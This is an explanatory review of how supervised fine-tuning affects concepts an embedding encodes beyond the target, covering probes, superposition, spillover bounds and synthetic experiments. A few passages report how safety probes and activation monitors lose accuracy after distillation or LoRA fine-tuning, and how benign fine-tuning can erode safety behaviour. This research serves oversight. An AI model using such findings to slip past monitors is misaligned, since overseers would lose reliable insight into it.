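# Whether supervised fine-tuning of embeddings disrupts unrelated concepts

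## Embeddings, concept directions and what counts as losing a concept

An embedding, also called an activation, hidden state or representation, is the vector of numbers that a model assigns to an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. Modern networks compute one at every layer, often with several thousand numbers. Search engines compare embeddings to find related documents, and classifiers take them as input. After pretraining on large, general datasets, a model produces embeddings that encode many properties of a text at once, such as its topic, language and tone. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples, pairs or demonstrations so that the embedding encodes one chosen property better. This property is the target concept, and any other property that the embedding already encoded is a bystander concept. Whether fine-tuning harms the bystander concepts depends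 on the definition of harm, and several definitions are possible in a vector space.

### Concepts as directions

Research on this question mostly assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in embedding space. The idea goes back to word vectors from 2013, in which emb("king") − emb("queen") was close to emb("man") − emb("woman"), where emb(x) is the embedding of an input x. This suggested that the difference between male and female was roughly the same vector across words. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes two common ways of finding such a vector: subtracting the embeddings of inputs that differ only in one concept, or training a linear classifier to predict the concept and using its weights.

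Pairs as clean as king and queen are hard to come by, so researchers often average instead. They collect inputs with the concept and inputs without it, compute the centroid (the mean embedding) of each group, μ₊ and μ₋, and scale the difference to length one:

u = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The scaling discards how far apart the groups lie. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, keeps that in a second number, the separation

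S = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two groups and the trace, tr, adds up the variances of all coordinates. Either number can change while the other stays put, so a study that reports only one leaves the other open.

A concept direction also depends on the layer where it is measured and on how the embeddings are scaled. Henry followed 17 concepts through 29 pretrained models, without any fine-tuning, and found that directions change a great deal from layer to layer. Across the layers where a concept takes shape, the cosine between its first and last direction averaged 0.285, against a noise floor of 0.970 for the estimate itself. Comparisons before and after fine-tuning therefore have to use the same layer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) got cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 within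 a single model family when he compared unscaled embeddings, because a few coordinates with very large values dominate the result. He divided both models' embeddings by the base model's standard deviations before comparing them.

Researchers disagree about how far the linear picture holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature (a pattern in the input that a model encodes) has its own linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features do. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models place on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, and it is hard to generalise because a result for one concept, layer and dataset is weak evidence about others. For example, one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30%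 in a larger one. The choice of concept matters as much. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear classifiers for "black or white" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers for "mine or yours" reached 99%. A concept may therefore seem absent because the model encodes the information in terms of a different one. For text-embedding models, *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) uses arcs on a curved surface instead of straight lines.

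### Two forms of supervised fine-tuning

One form adds a classification head, an output layer with a weight vector wₖ for each class k. The head turns the scores wₖ·emb(x) into probabilities,

pₖ = exp(wₖ·emb(x)) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·emb(x)),

and the cross-entropy loss, −log p for the correct class, is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. Training usually adjusts the head and the layers beneath it together. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, used this recipe on BERT, an early transformer language model: they passed the final-layer embedding of a marker at the start of the input through a new output layer, which predicted whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations uses the same loss, with every token in the vocabulary as a class.

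The other form, contrastive training, has no classes and works on pairs. A pair might consist of a question q and the passage p that answers it. The model embeds both, together with passages that answer other questions, and computes a similarity s for each combination, usually the cosine. A common loss is

−log [ exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, pⱼ)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the right passage and all the wrong ones, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss penalises near misses. Its gradient pulls matching embeddings together and pushes the others apart.

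Neither loss contains a term for a bystander concept or fixes the orientation of the space. If all embeddings are rotated in the same way, the cosines between them stay the same, and so does the contrastive loss. The cross-entropy also stays the same if the weight vectors of the classification head are rotated with the embeddings. Whether such a rotation counts as a change is partly a matter of convention. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. Rotated copies of a space can be treated as equivalent, but a classifier trained on the old embeddings may give different results on the rotated ones.

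### Moved, weakened or erased

Fine-tuning can affect an unrelated concept in three ways. The concept's direction can change, leaving it as readable as before but along a different vector. Its signal can weaken, so that embeddings of inputs with and without the concept lie closer together relative to their spread. Or its information can disappear, so that no classifier of any kind could recover it.

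Researchers tell these cases apart with probes, simple classifiers that predict a concept from an embedding. They train a frozen probe on the base model's embeddings and apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model's, but train a refitted probe on the fine-tuned embeddings themselves. A frozen probe can fail after any of the three outcomes, but a refitted probe can still detect a concept that has moved, so its accuracy drops only when the signal has weakened or gone. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) uses refitted probes, defining representation forgetting as the best linear classifier's accuracy before new training minus the best linear classifier's accuracy afterward.

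For example, suppose an embedding has three axes, with the target concept on axis 1. A bystander concept is present half the time, adding +1 to axis 2 when present and −1 when absent. Every axis also has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold at zero on axis 2 errs only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, so it detects the bystander concept with accuracy Φ(1/0.5) = Φ(2), about 97.7%, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Fine-tuning might then do any of the following.

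| Change to the bystander concept | Cosine of old and new direction | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Turns 30° from axis 2 towards axis 3 | 0.87 | 95.8% | 97.7% |
| Moves whole to axis 3 | 0 | 50% | 97.7% |
| Both groups shift by +1 along axis 2 | 1 | 75% | 97.7% |
| Stays on axis 2 but shrinks to ±0.1 | 1 | 58% | 58% |
| Disappears | undefined | 50% | 50% |

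The cosine between a concept's old and new directions cannot replace a test of whether the concept is still readable. The move to axis 3 puts the new direction at right angles to the old one, yet a refitted probe loses no accuracy. Shrinkage to ±0.1 leaves the direction unchanged but removes most of the accuracy. The shift along axis 2 is an example of cluster displacement, the movement of centroids between the base and the fine-tuned model. Direction and separation survive, but the frozen probe's threshold is now wrong. Many studies score probes by AUC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one. AUC ignores a shift that both groups share, so a frozen probe can keep its AUC and still misclassify a quarter of its inputs. Distinguishing a weak signal from an absent one also requires enough test data. With 100 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near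 50% is five points, so 58% could easily be luck.

In the row for the 30° turn, the frozen probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the groups. Tsatsos derives this rule for any two equal, round Gaussian clouds and checks it on real models. He trained probes on four base models to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones, then applied them unchanged to the models' DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which DeepSeek had made by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples. The difference-of-means direction turned by 30.5° to 35.1°, so the rule predicts that a frozen probe keeps 82 to 86% of the separation. The probes kept 88 to 98%, and their AUC changed by at most 0.011 in either direction. They may have kept more than predicted because part of the turn was at right angles to their weights, where it cannot affect the score. A sizeable turn therefore barely affected the probes' performance, though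 the result covers only one distillation recipe and probes trained on 450 prompts.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found larger losses in frozen probes after fine-tuning two chat models with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. The median AUC of frozen probes fell by 0.037, and 43% of the combinations he tested lost 0.05 or more. Refitting the probes recovered a median 98% of the loss in the 42 cases he checked, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly moved the concepts rather than erasing them. The choice of bystander concept may explain much of the difference between his results and Tsatsos's. Duan's most stable probe used the same set of prompts as Tsatsos's, while his probes for personal information performed by far the worst.

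Training can cause outright loss of a concept, or it can change how the embeddings encode the concept so that old probes fail. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports both outcomes in small language models, though neither came from fine-tuning on labels. Continued training drove old probes to near chance within 1,500 steps, but an affine map from the new embeddings to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored them in all nine cases. Rotation accounted for only about half of that drift. A different objective, which pulled embeddings towards their own lossy reconstructions, also lowered the accuracy of newly trained probes, while language-modelling performance did not change. Mixed cases may be the most common. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) reports that in image models that learn tasks in sequence, a linear map restored most of the lost probe accuracy, but restored all of it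 under only one training strategy.

Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one reveals less when a concept both rotates and weakens. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792. They warn against treating the refitted probe's drop of 0.07 as loss and the remaining 0.08 of the frozen probe's drop as rotation. A concept that turns towards a noisier part of the space moves and weakens at the same time. A linear refitted probe can also miss information that the model now encodes nonlinearly, so its failure is good evidence that the concept has weakened but only suggestive evidence that it has been erased.

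The model's output is an even less reliable guide to whether the embedding still holds a concept. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the other half. But when a dropped rule appeared in the context, the embedding stayed almost the same as for a retained rule with the same meaning, and it began to drift only after orders of magnitude more training. Output and embedding can also differ after deliberate attempts to remove knowledge. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that a refitted probe can recover an image class that the classifier's output has apparently forgotten, although it classifies one of the seven removal methods it tests as destructive. Later layers of a network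 resemble frozen probes. If they keep reading a feature along an outdated direction, the feature disappears from the output while the embedding still holds it. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) call this readout misalignment in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*.

### Unrelated in which sense

The word "unrelated" is also ambiguous in the claim that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated concepts. In everyday use, two concepts are unrelated when they differ in subject, as the harmfulness of a request differs from its length. Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions for concepts unrelated to safety in this sense, using labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or exceeds the median length. Under distillation, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every model family. The training data consisted of a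 reasoning model's outputs, so safety was hardly the target concept either. The whole space had moved, so a 30° rotation was not evidence of a change specific to safety.

Two concepts about different subjects can still be statistically dependent in a particular dataset, meaning that knowing whether an input has one helps predict whether it has the other. For example, harmful requests may well be longer than harmless ones in a training set, and a model can then lower its loss by using length. Dependence also distorts measurement. Suppose that in the three-axis example, 90% of inputs with the target concept also have the bystander, while only 10% of inputs without it do. The difference of means is then (2, 1.6, 0) for the target and (1.6, 2, 0) for the bystander. The cosine between them is 0.98, although the model represents the two concepts on perpendicular axes. A researcher who measured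 the bystander direction on balanced inputs before fine-tuning and on these inputs afterwards would report a 39° turn even if the model had not changed.

The third sense is orthogonality, which means that the two concept directions meet at a right angle in the embedding. Masip and colleagues distinguish this from a pattern in the data by measuring how often two features are active together separately from how much their vectors overlap. Orthogonality in the base model is weak evidence that two concepts have nothing to do with each other because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates, the typical cosine between two random vectors is about 0.016. A model that encodes more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, also cannot make all of them exactly orthogonal.

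Nearly any training changes nearly every concept direction. The main question is therefore whether a bystander concept that is independent of the target in the training data becomes harder to separate, even with a refitted probe, and whether it loses more separation than it would have under further training on something else. A related question is whether two models with similar scores on the target can preserve different bystanders.

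## Theory: how training on one concept changes the encoding of others

The fine-tuning loss has no term for bystander concepts, so training can affect them only indirectly. Part of the effect comes from overlap in the embedding space. If two concepts' vectors overlap, changing one vector alters how well a classifier can read the other concept. The rest comes from the weights, because the same parameters compute many features. Masip and colleagues modelled the effect of overlapping vectors. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved a lower bound on the effect of shared weights.

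### Superposition and allocated capacity

Superposition lets a model encode more than m features in an m-dimensional embedding, but their vectors overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with small networks that compressed five features into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. When the features were dense (active in most or all inputs), the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90%, it stored all five, with their vectors arranged as a pentagon. Sparse features rarely occur together, so their overlap seldom causes errors, and a nonlinear output layer can filter out small errors.

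The arrangement depends on the data. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon rarer, the other vectors moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with no vector for the rare feature. Fine-tuning data usually has a different mix of concepts from pretraining data, so a similar rearrangement could leave an unrelated concept without a vector. However, Elhage and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on each mix, and gradient descent had trouble moving between arrangements, so a short fine-tuning run may never reach the new one.

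Allocated capacity measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself. Masip and colleagues take the formula from Elhage and colleagues. If φᵢ is the vector that encodes feature i, then

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose vector is orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1, and a feature without a vector has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) finds that the best allocation often gives a feature either a full dimension or nothing, depending on how much the feature lowers the loss. A bystander concept that does nothing for the fine-tuning loss would therefore get no capacity if training ran all the way to the optimum.

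In the framework of Masip and colleagues, training can rotate a feature's vector or change its length. Suppose features 1 and 2 start at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each has a capacity of 1. If feature 2 rotates to (0.6, 0.8), the dot product of the two vectors becomes 0.6, and both capacities fall to 1/(1 + 0.36), about 0.74. If feature 2 also halves in length, to (0.3, 0.4), its capacity falls further, to 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.09), about 0.41, while feature 1's capacity rises to 1/(1 + 0.09), about 0.92. Masip and colleagues call this loss of length fading. Fading lowers a feature's capacity only if the feature overlaps with another.

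Rotation also causes readout misalignment. A readout is a vector r for which r·emb(x) estimates how active a feature is. Before the rotation, (1, 0) is the readout for feature 1 and (0, 1) is the readout for feature 2. Afterwards, (0, 1) gives 0.8 times the activation of feature 2, and (1, 0) gives the activation of feature 1 plus 0.6 times that of feature 2. The old readout for feature 1 is now wrong whenever feature 2 is active, even though the vector of feature 1 did not move, so a study that compared only the old and new directions of feature 1 would miss the error.

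### When lost capacity matters

A linear readout can recover a feature perfectly even when the feature's vector is not orthogonal to all the others, although Masip and colleagues state that orthogonality is required. For example, if features 1 and 2 have vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the readout (0, 1.25) gives 0 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2, and the readout (1, −0.75) gives the reverse. Their claim holds for a readout that points along the feature's own vector, but a trained classifier can use a different direction that cancels the overlap. These two features are not in superposition by the criterion of Elhage and colleagues, which in effect requires linearly dependent vectors, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a geometric definition can also cover features that fit within the available dimensions.

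Overlap does make features harder to detect once the embedding contains noise, meaning anything else that varies from input to input. The exact readout has to be longer when vectors overlap, and a longer readout amplifies the noise. In the table below, feature 1 stays at (1, 0), feature 2 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each coordinate has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. Feature 2 counts as present when its exact readout is above 0.5.

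| Vector of feature 2 | Capacity of feature 1 | Capacity of feature 2 | Exact readout of feature 2 | Accuracy for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 97.7% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.74 | (0, 1.25) | 94.5% |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.92 | 0.41 | (0, 2.5) | 78.8% |
| (0, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | 84.1% |

Capacity is thus an imperfect guide to readability. A feature that shrinks to half its length without overlapping another keeps a capacity of 1, but this readout detects it less reliably than the full-length feature with a capacity of 0.74. To judge whether training has made an untargeted concept harder to read, a researcher also needs the vectors' lengths and, preferably, a refitted probe.

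Lost capacity also matters when features outnumber dimensions, even without noise. Suppose we add a third feature at (0, 1) to the ones at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). An exact linear readout for the feature at (0.6, 0.8) would have to return 0 for both of the others, and only the zero vector does that. So no linear readout of that feature is exact for every combination of features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that a linear decoder can recover within a set tolerance from features that need a nonlinear one.

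In large embeddings, the problem is milder than this example suggests. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear decoding is a stricter requirement than linear representation, but that the number of decodable features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons if few features are active at once. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if k out of m features are active in a given input, on the order of k log m dimensions are enough to read them with high probability. A guarantee for all inputs at once requires quadratic scaling.

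### What a gradient step does to a feature

Masip and colleagues use what they call the feature-reader model to work out which features a new task moves. An input x has known feature activations fᵢ(x), none of them negative, and its embedding is the sum of the feature vectors weighted by these activations. A readout vector w turns the embedding into a prediction, ŷ = w·emb(x). After learning task A, the model trains on task B with a new readout, using gradient descent on the squared error ½(ŷ − y)². The expected change to the vector of feature i in one step is

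Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ γⱼaᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w.

The symbols have the following meanings, with all averages taken over the data for task B:

- η is the step size.
- γⱼ = w·φⱼ is the alignment of the readout with feature j, or how strongly the prediction relies on that feature.
- aᵢⱼ = E[fᵢfⱼ] is the co-activation of features i and j, which is large when they are often active together.
- βᵢ = E[y fᵢ] is the contribution of feature i, or how well it predicts the label.

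The bracket equals E[fᵢ(ŷ − y)]. A feature's vector therefore moves if the model's predictions are too high or too low on average when the feature is active, and it always moves along w.

In the best case, the two tasks use disjoint sets of features. A feature that never occurs in task B has zero co-activation and zero contribution, so its vector does not change unless training uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, including those of inactive features. Few bystander concepts in text are likely to be absent from task B, because every text has a length, a tone and a language, whatever property the labels encode.

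In this analysis, the worst case is a feature that both tasks use in conflicting ways, such as one that predicts a positive label in task A and a negative label in task B. The push is strongest when the feature often co-occurs with others that the new readout relies on. If a feature is active but uninformative (βᵢ near zero), nothing in the loss favors preserving it.

Training can push a feature's vector even when the feature is statistically independent of the target. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent features, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label be +1 when f₁ = 1 and −1 when f₁ = 0. Feature 2 has zero contribution to the task, but both features are active in a quarter of inputs, so a₁₂ = 0.25. Once the readout uses feature 1, the vector of feature 2 receives an update of −0.25ηγ₁w, even if it was orthogonal to w. The squared error is lowest at γ₁ = 4/3 and γ₂ = −2/3,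 so the trained model uses feature 2 even though it carries no information about the label.

This happens because the feature-reader model has no bias term, a constant added to every prediction. The label equals 2f₁ − 1, and without a constant the model uses feature 2 as a poor substitute for the −1. If the readout has a bias set to its best value, covariances replace the co-activations and contributions in the update. Independent features have a covariance of zero, so feature 2 receives only −0.25ηγ₂w, which is zero if feature 2's vector is orthogonal to the readout.

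If the vector and the readout overlap, the update removes the part of the vector along w. Suppose w stays at (1, 0) and feature 2 starts at (0.6, 0.8). Its vector then moves to (0, 0.8), a turn of 37°. A readout of (0, 1.25) recovers feature 2 exactly before and after the move, with the same noise. An independent bystander concept can therefore change direction considerably without becoming harder to read.

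A head with several outputs has a readout vector for each, and their effects on a feature add up. A feature that contributes nothing to the task is unaffected if its vector is orthogonal to all the readout vectors, but in the worst case p readouts leave only m − p dimensions for such features. A two-class head leaves almost the whole space available, but a language model's vocabulary is usually larger than its embedding dimension, so its output layer may leave none.

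The loss function also affects forgetting. If the output layer still includes classes from an earlier task, training on new classes pushes features away from the old classes' weight vectors. With squared error, this push grows with the old classes' raw scores. With cross-entropy, it depends on the probability the model assigns to the old classes, so it fades once the model classifies the new examples confidently. Masip and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy may therefore cause milder forgetting.

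### Simulations and the effect of depth

Masip and colleagues simulated the model with 80 features in a 20-dimensional embedding. Each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, and the model learned five regression tasks in turn, with five readouts per task. Forgetting was greatest when all features occurred in every task but each task's labels depended on only some of them. The feature vectors faded and overlapped more, and the old readouts picked up irrelevant features. Adding readouts made the damage worse. When each task had its own features, the model forgot little of the earlier tasks.

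They also varied how many features the tasks shared and whether the shared features kept their roles. Their forgetting score is the fraction of its original accuracy that a task later loses. With all features shared, the score was 0.21 when the features kept their roles, 0.33 when the roles reversed and 0.36 when the old features became uninformative. Conflict therefore caused slightly less forgetting than irrelevance, although conflict is the worst case in the analysis. This suggests that bystander concepts are vulnerable, because they are typically active in the fine-tuning data but irrelevant to its labels.

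Much of the forgetting came from misaligned readouts. At intermediate settings for both shared features and roles, the forgetting score was 0.26 for task accuracy but only 0.12 for linear probes. When the tasks shared all features in the same roles, the probes lost almost nothing. The feature vectors had grown longer, so the old readouts returned values that were too large. When the roles were reversed, the probes lost 0.16 even though the features' capacities and lengths had increased. Masip and colleagues attribute this loss to the vectors shifting relative to one another, which average capacity does not measure.

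The basic one-layer model also assumes that training can change each feature's vector independently. In a deep network, however, every vector depends on several layers of shared weights. When Masip and colleagues added linear layers to the encoder, tasks with shared features lost most of their capacity. Even tasks with disjoint features were partly forgotten, apparently because the vectors grew and no longer matched the old readouts. The one-layer model predicts no change for disjoint features, so having disjoint features protects a task less in a real network than the model predicts.

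Overlap endangers some features more than others. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained a nonlinear encoder on a series of synthetic classification tasks and tracked the length of each feature's vector. Features with short, heavily overlapping vectors shrank the most, while features with long vectors stayed long even in crowded parts of the space. If this carries over to fine-tuning, concepts that the pretrained model encodes weakly are most at risk. But the researchers replayed examples from earlier tasks during training, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do, and they measured vector length rather than classification accuracy.

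### A Vision Transformer trained on tasks in sequence

Masip and colleagues looked for the same changes in a small Vision Transformer, an image model that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Theirs had six layers and 128-dimensional embeddings. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five pairs and trained the model on one pair after another, starting with dogs and trucks and using a separate classification head for each pair. They took feature vectors from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary trained jointly on the five checkpoints, and tracked the five most important features for each task.

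Accuracy on earlier pairs fell as training continued. The overlap between features stayed largely stable but the feature vectors became shorter, so Masip and colleagues attribute most of the forgetting to fading. Many of the important features responded to backgrounds such as asphalt or grass. These features stayed active in later tasks, but their relation to the labels changed, much like the shared features in the simulations.

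Masip and colleagues tested whether misaligned readouts caused the drop in accuracy by building new heads from the features' current vectors, weighted by each feature's original importance. If the features had only rotated, these heads should have restored the old accuracy. They did so only for dogs and trucks, which shared features with the next pair, cats and automobiles. For the other pairs, accuracy improved marginally.

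This supports the case for fading, but it does not show that the information was gone. A trained classifier can compensate for a short vector by amplifying it, though this also increases noise. Masip and colleagues calculated the weights of their new heads from a formula instead of training them, so a refitted probe might have recovered more. The crosscoder's features are also approximations, with only 192 dictionary entries for each layer.

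Other results suggest the form of the damage depends on the setup. When all ten classes shared one head, the vectors shrank less but overlapped more. In the original setup, two earlier layers gained capacity while the last layer lost it. Masip and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary. The earlier tasks were narrow two-class problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about how fine-tuning affects the wide range of concepts in a model pretrained on general data.

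### A lower bound on spillover

Awasthi and colleagues start from the weights instead of individual features. They define spillover as the average squared change in a model's outputs on inputs that the fine-tuning was not meant to affect. Their theorem gives conditions under which some spillover is unavoidable.

A linear model with output θ·x, for parameters θ and input x, illustrates the argument. Gradient descent on a set of training examples only adds multiples of their inputs to θ, so the total change Δ lies in the span of those inputs. The output for any other input x changes by Δ·x. The average squared change in output is ΔᵀKΔ, where K is the average of xxᵀ over the other inputs. If ω² is the smallest value of vᵀKv for any unit vector v in the span of the training inputs, this average is at least ω²‖Δ‖².

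Δ also has a minimum size, because it must correct the model's initial errors on the training examples. If r₀ is the vector of these errors and σ is the largest singular value of the matrix of training inputs, then ‖Δ‖ is at least ‖r₀‖/σ. Combining the two inequalities gives

average squared change ≥ (ω‖r₀‖/σ)².

For example, suppose the only training example is (1, 0) and its output has to rise by 1. Gradient descent changes θ by (1, 0). If the first coordinate of every other input is 0, no other output changes. If it is always 0.5 or −0.5, every other output rises or falls by 0.5, regardless of its input's second coordinate.

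For a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. The gradients at the training examples span what Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space, and ω becomes the tangent-space overlap. It measures how sensitive outputs on other inputs are to a weight change in the direction within that space that affects them least. The same bound holds up to a constant factor.

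The theorem covers gradient descent on a squared error, with far fewer training outputs than weights. It assumes lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the gradients stay almost constant, so small weight changes do not rule out spillover. The weights must move somewhat to fit the new labels, and how this affects other concepts depends on the direction of the movement. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* (2026) likewise reports that models whose weights have moved a similar distance can differ greatly in how well they retain broad capabilities.

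Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small synthetic models. They generated two populations of inputs, each close to its own six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and varied how many directions the subspaces shared. After pretraining on both populations, they fine-tuned on 32 examples from one and measured spillover on the other. In a linear model, average spillover rose from 0.0026 when the subspaces shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a model with one attention layer, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. In a separate test with 100 examples, a penalty on weight changes reduced the movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was high.

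Another of their experiments is less persuasive because it does not separate distance from scale. They moved the second population farther from the training examples by increasing its variance, and spillover grew. They take this as evidence against the idea that distance protects unrelated inputs, but larger inputs amplify the effect of any change in a linear model's weights.

The bound is a limited account of what happens to bystander concepts, because it covers all changes in output, including harmless ones. If a model's output is itself an embedding, rotating the whole space counts as spillover even though a refitted probe would perform just as well. The bound also weakens with more training data, because ω reflects the least sensitive direction in a space that grows with every example. With many thousands of fine-tuning examples, ω may be close to zero even if the overlap in most directions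 is large. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that their mechanism could explain why narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes how large language models behave on unrelated prompts, but they have not tested it on such models.

A small ω does not rule out spillover either, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with any amount of it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that in aligned language models, weight updates that start orthogonal to safety-critical directions do not stay orthogonal under gradient descent, because the loss surface curves in ways that a first-order approximation misses. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics tutoring, can then weaken a model's safety behaviour even though the initial gradients show no conflict.

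## Controlled experiments: what label supervision suppresses

In simulations by Masip and colleagues, training did the most damage to features that were active in the new data but irrelevant to its labels. This is hard to check in natural images and texts, because nobody has a full list of their features or controls how they correlate. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this problem by generating inputs with known features. They asked whether a network becomes sensitive to the labelled feature by enhancing it or by suppressing the rest.

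### Known features in synthetic images

Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, from random weights on two kinds of images. Each network learned to classify one feature while the others varied independently of it. The Navon images show a large letter built from small copies of a different letter, so the large letter supplies the shape and the small ones the texture. The Trifeature images show one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. Hermann and Lampinen then fitted a linear probe for each feature to the trained network's embeddings and compared its accuracy with that of a probe fitted to an untrained network's embeddings.

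The untrained networks were a strong baseline because random weights preserve a lot of information. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified both the shape and the texture of the Navon images with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% by chance. Probes could also read the colour of the Trifeature images perfectly before any training.

Label supervision made the labelled feature easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at ceiling. It also made the irrelevant features harder to decode than in the untrained network, though they could still be decoded above chance.

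Hermann and Lampinen tested whether networks encode a non-target feature better when it helps to predict the label. They paired each value of the target feature with a value of another feature, for example triangles with red, and varied how often the pairing held. At a setting of 0.5, half of the triangles were red. The target still predicted the label perfectly. In most settings, the trained networks encoded the correlated feature only as well as an untrained network or worse, and the strength of the correlation made little difference. AlexNet encoded it slightly better than the untrained network only at 0.9.

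Training could also make a feature less readable even when that feature predicted the label perfectly. When shape and colour both predicted the label without error, colour was almost perfectly readable after training, but shape was less readable in two of AlexNet's layers than before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more readable than texture. This order of colour, shape, then texture matches how readable the features were in the untrained networks.

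An easy feature can even displace a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a small fully connected network on strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string held a feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half held a feature that requires an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time. Once the easier one matched it 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easier one, and probes could no longer read the harder one reliably. Nonlinear probes with more training data did little better, so the failure was not just a limitation of linear probes. Probes could still read individual digits with about 80% accuracy, even when their half of the string was uninformative, which shows that the network had kept much of the raw input but not the combination of digits that made up the harder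 feature.

Easy features also distort comparisons between whole embedding spaces. On a standard similarity measure, a network that had learned to report both binary features looked similar to one that had learned only the easy feature. A high similarity score can therefore hide what happened to a harder concept. Lampinen and colleagues studied this bias further in 2024.

### Neural collapse

The networks above stopped at their best validation accuracy. If training continues long after a classifier labels every training example correctly, the suppression can become much more severe. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that the last-layer embeddings of each class then shrink towards the class centroid, a tendency they called neural collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measure it with the ratio

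V = E‖emb(x) − μ_y‖² / Eᵢ‖μᵢ − μ‖²,

where μ_y is the centroid of the class that x belongs to and μ is the mean of all the class centroids. The numerator is the variance within classes and the denominator is the variance between them. Full collapse means V = 0.

Suppose a model is trained only to tell dogs from cats. Nothing in this task rewards keeping breeds apart. Each animal has a long-haired and a short-haired breed. The animal is at ±1 on axis 1 and the breed is at ±1 on axis 2, and both axes have independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance within each class is 0.25 on axis 1 and 1.25 on axis 2, so V = 1.5. Training could change this embedding in several ways.

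| Change | V | Refitted probe for breed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 97.7% |
| Dogs and cats move ten times farther apart | 0.015 | 97.7% |
| Axis 2 shrinks tenfold, noise included | 0.26 | 97.7% |
| Breeds shrink to ±0.1, noise stays the same | 0.51 | 58% |
| Each class becomes a single point | 0 | 50% |

When V = 0, a probe cannot read breed from the embeddings, but a small positive V doesn't necessarily mean that any breed information has been lost. V can fall a hundredfold just because the classes move apart, and the probe for breed then performs as well as before. Evidence that collapse harms unrelated concepts therefore has to come from tests on other tasks.

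### When collapse hurts and when it helps

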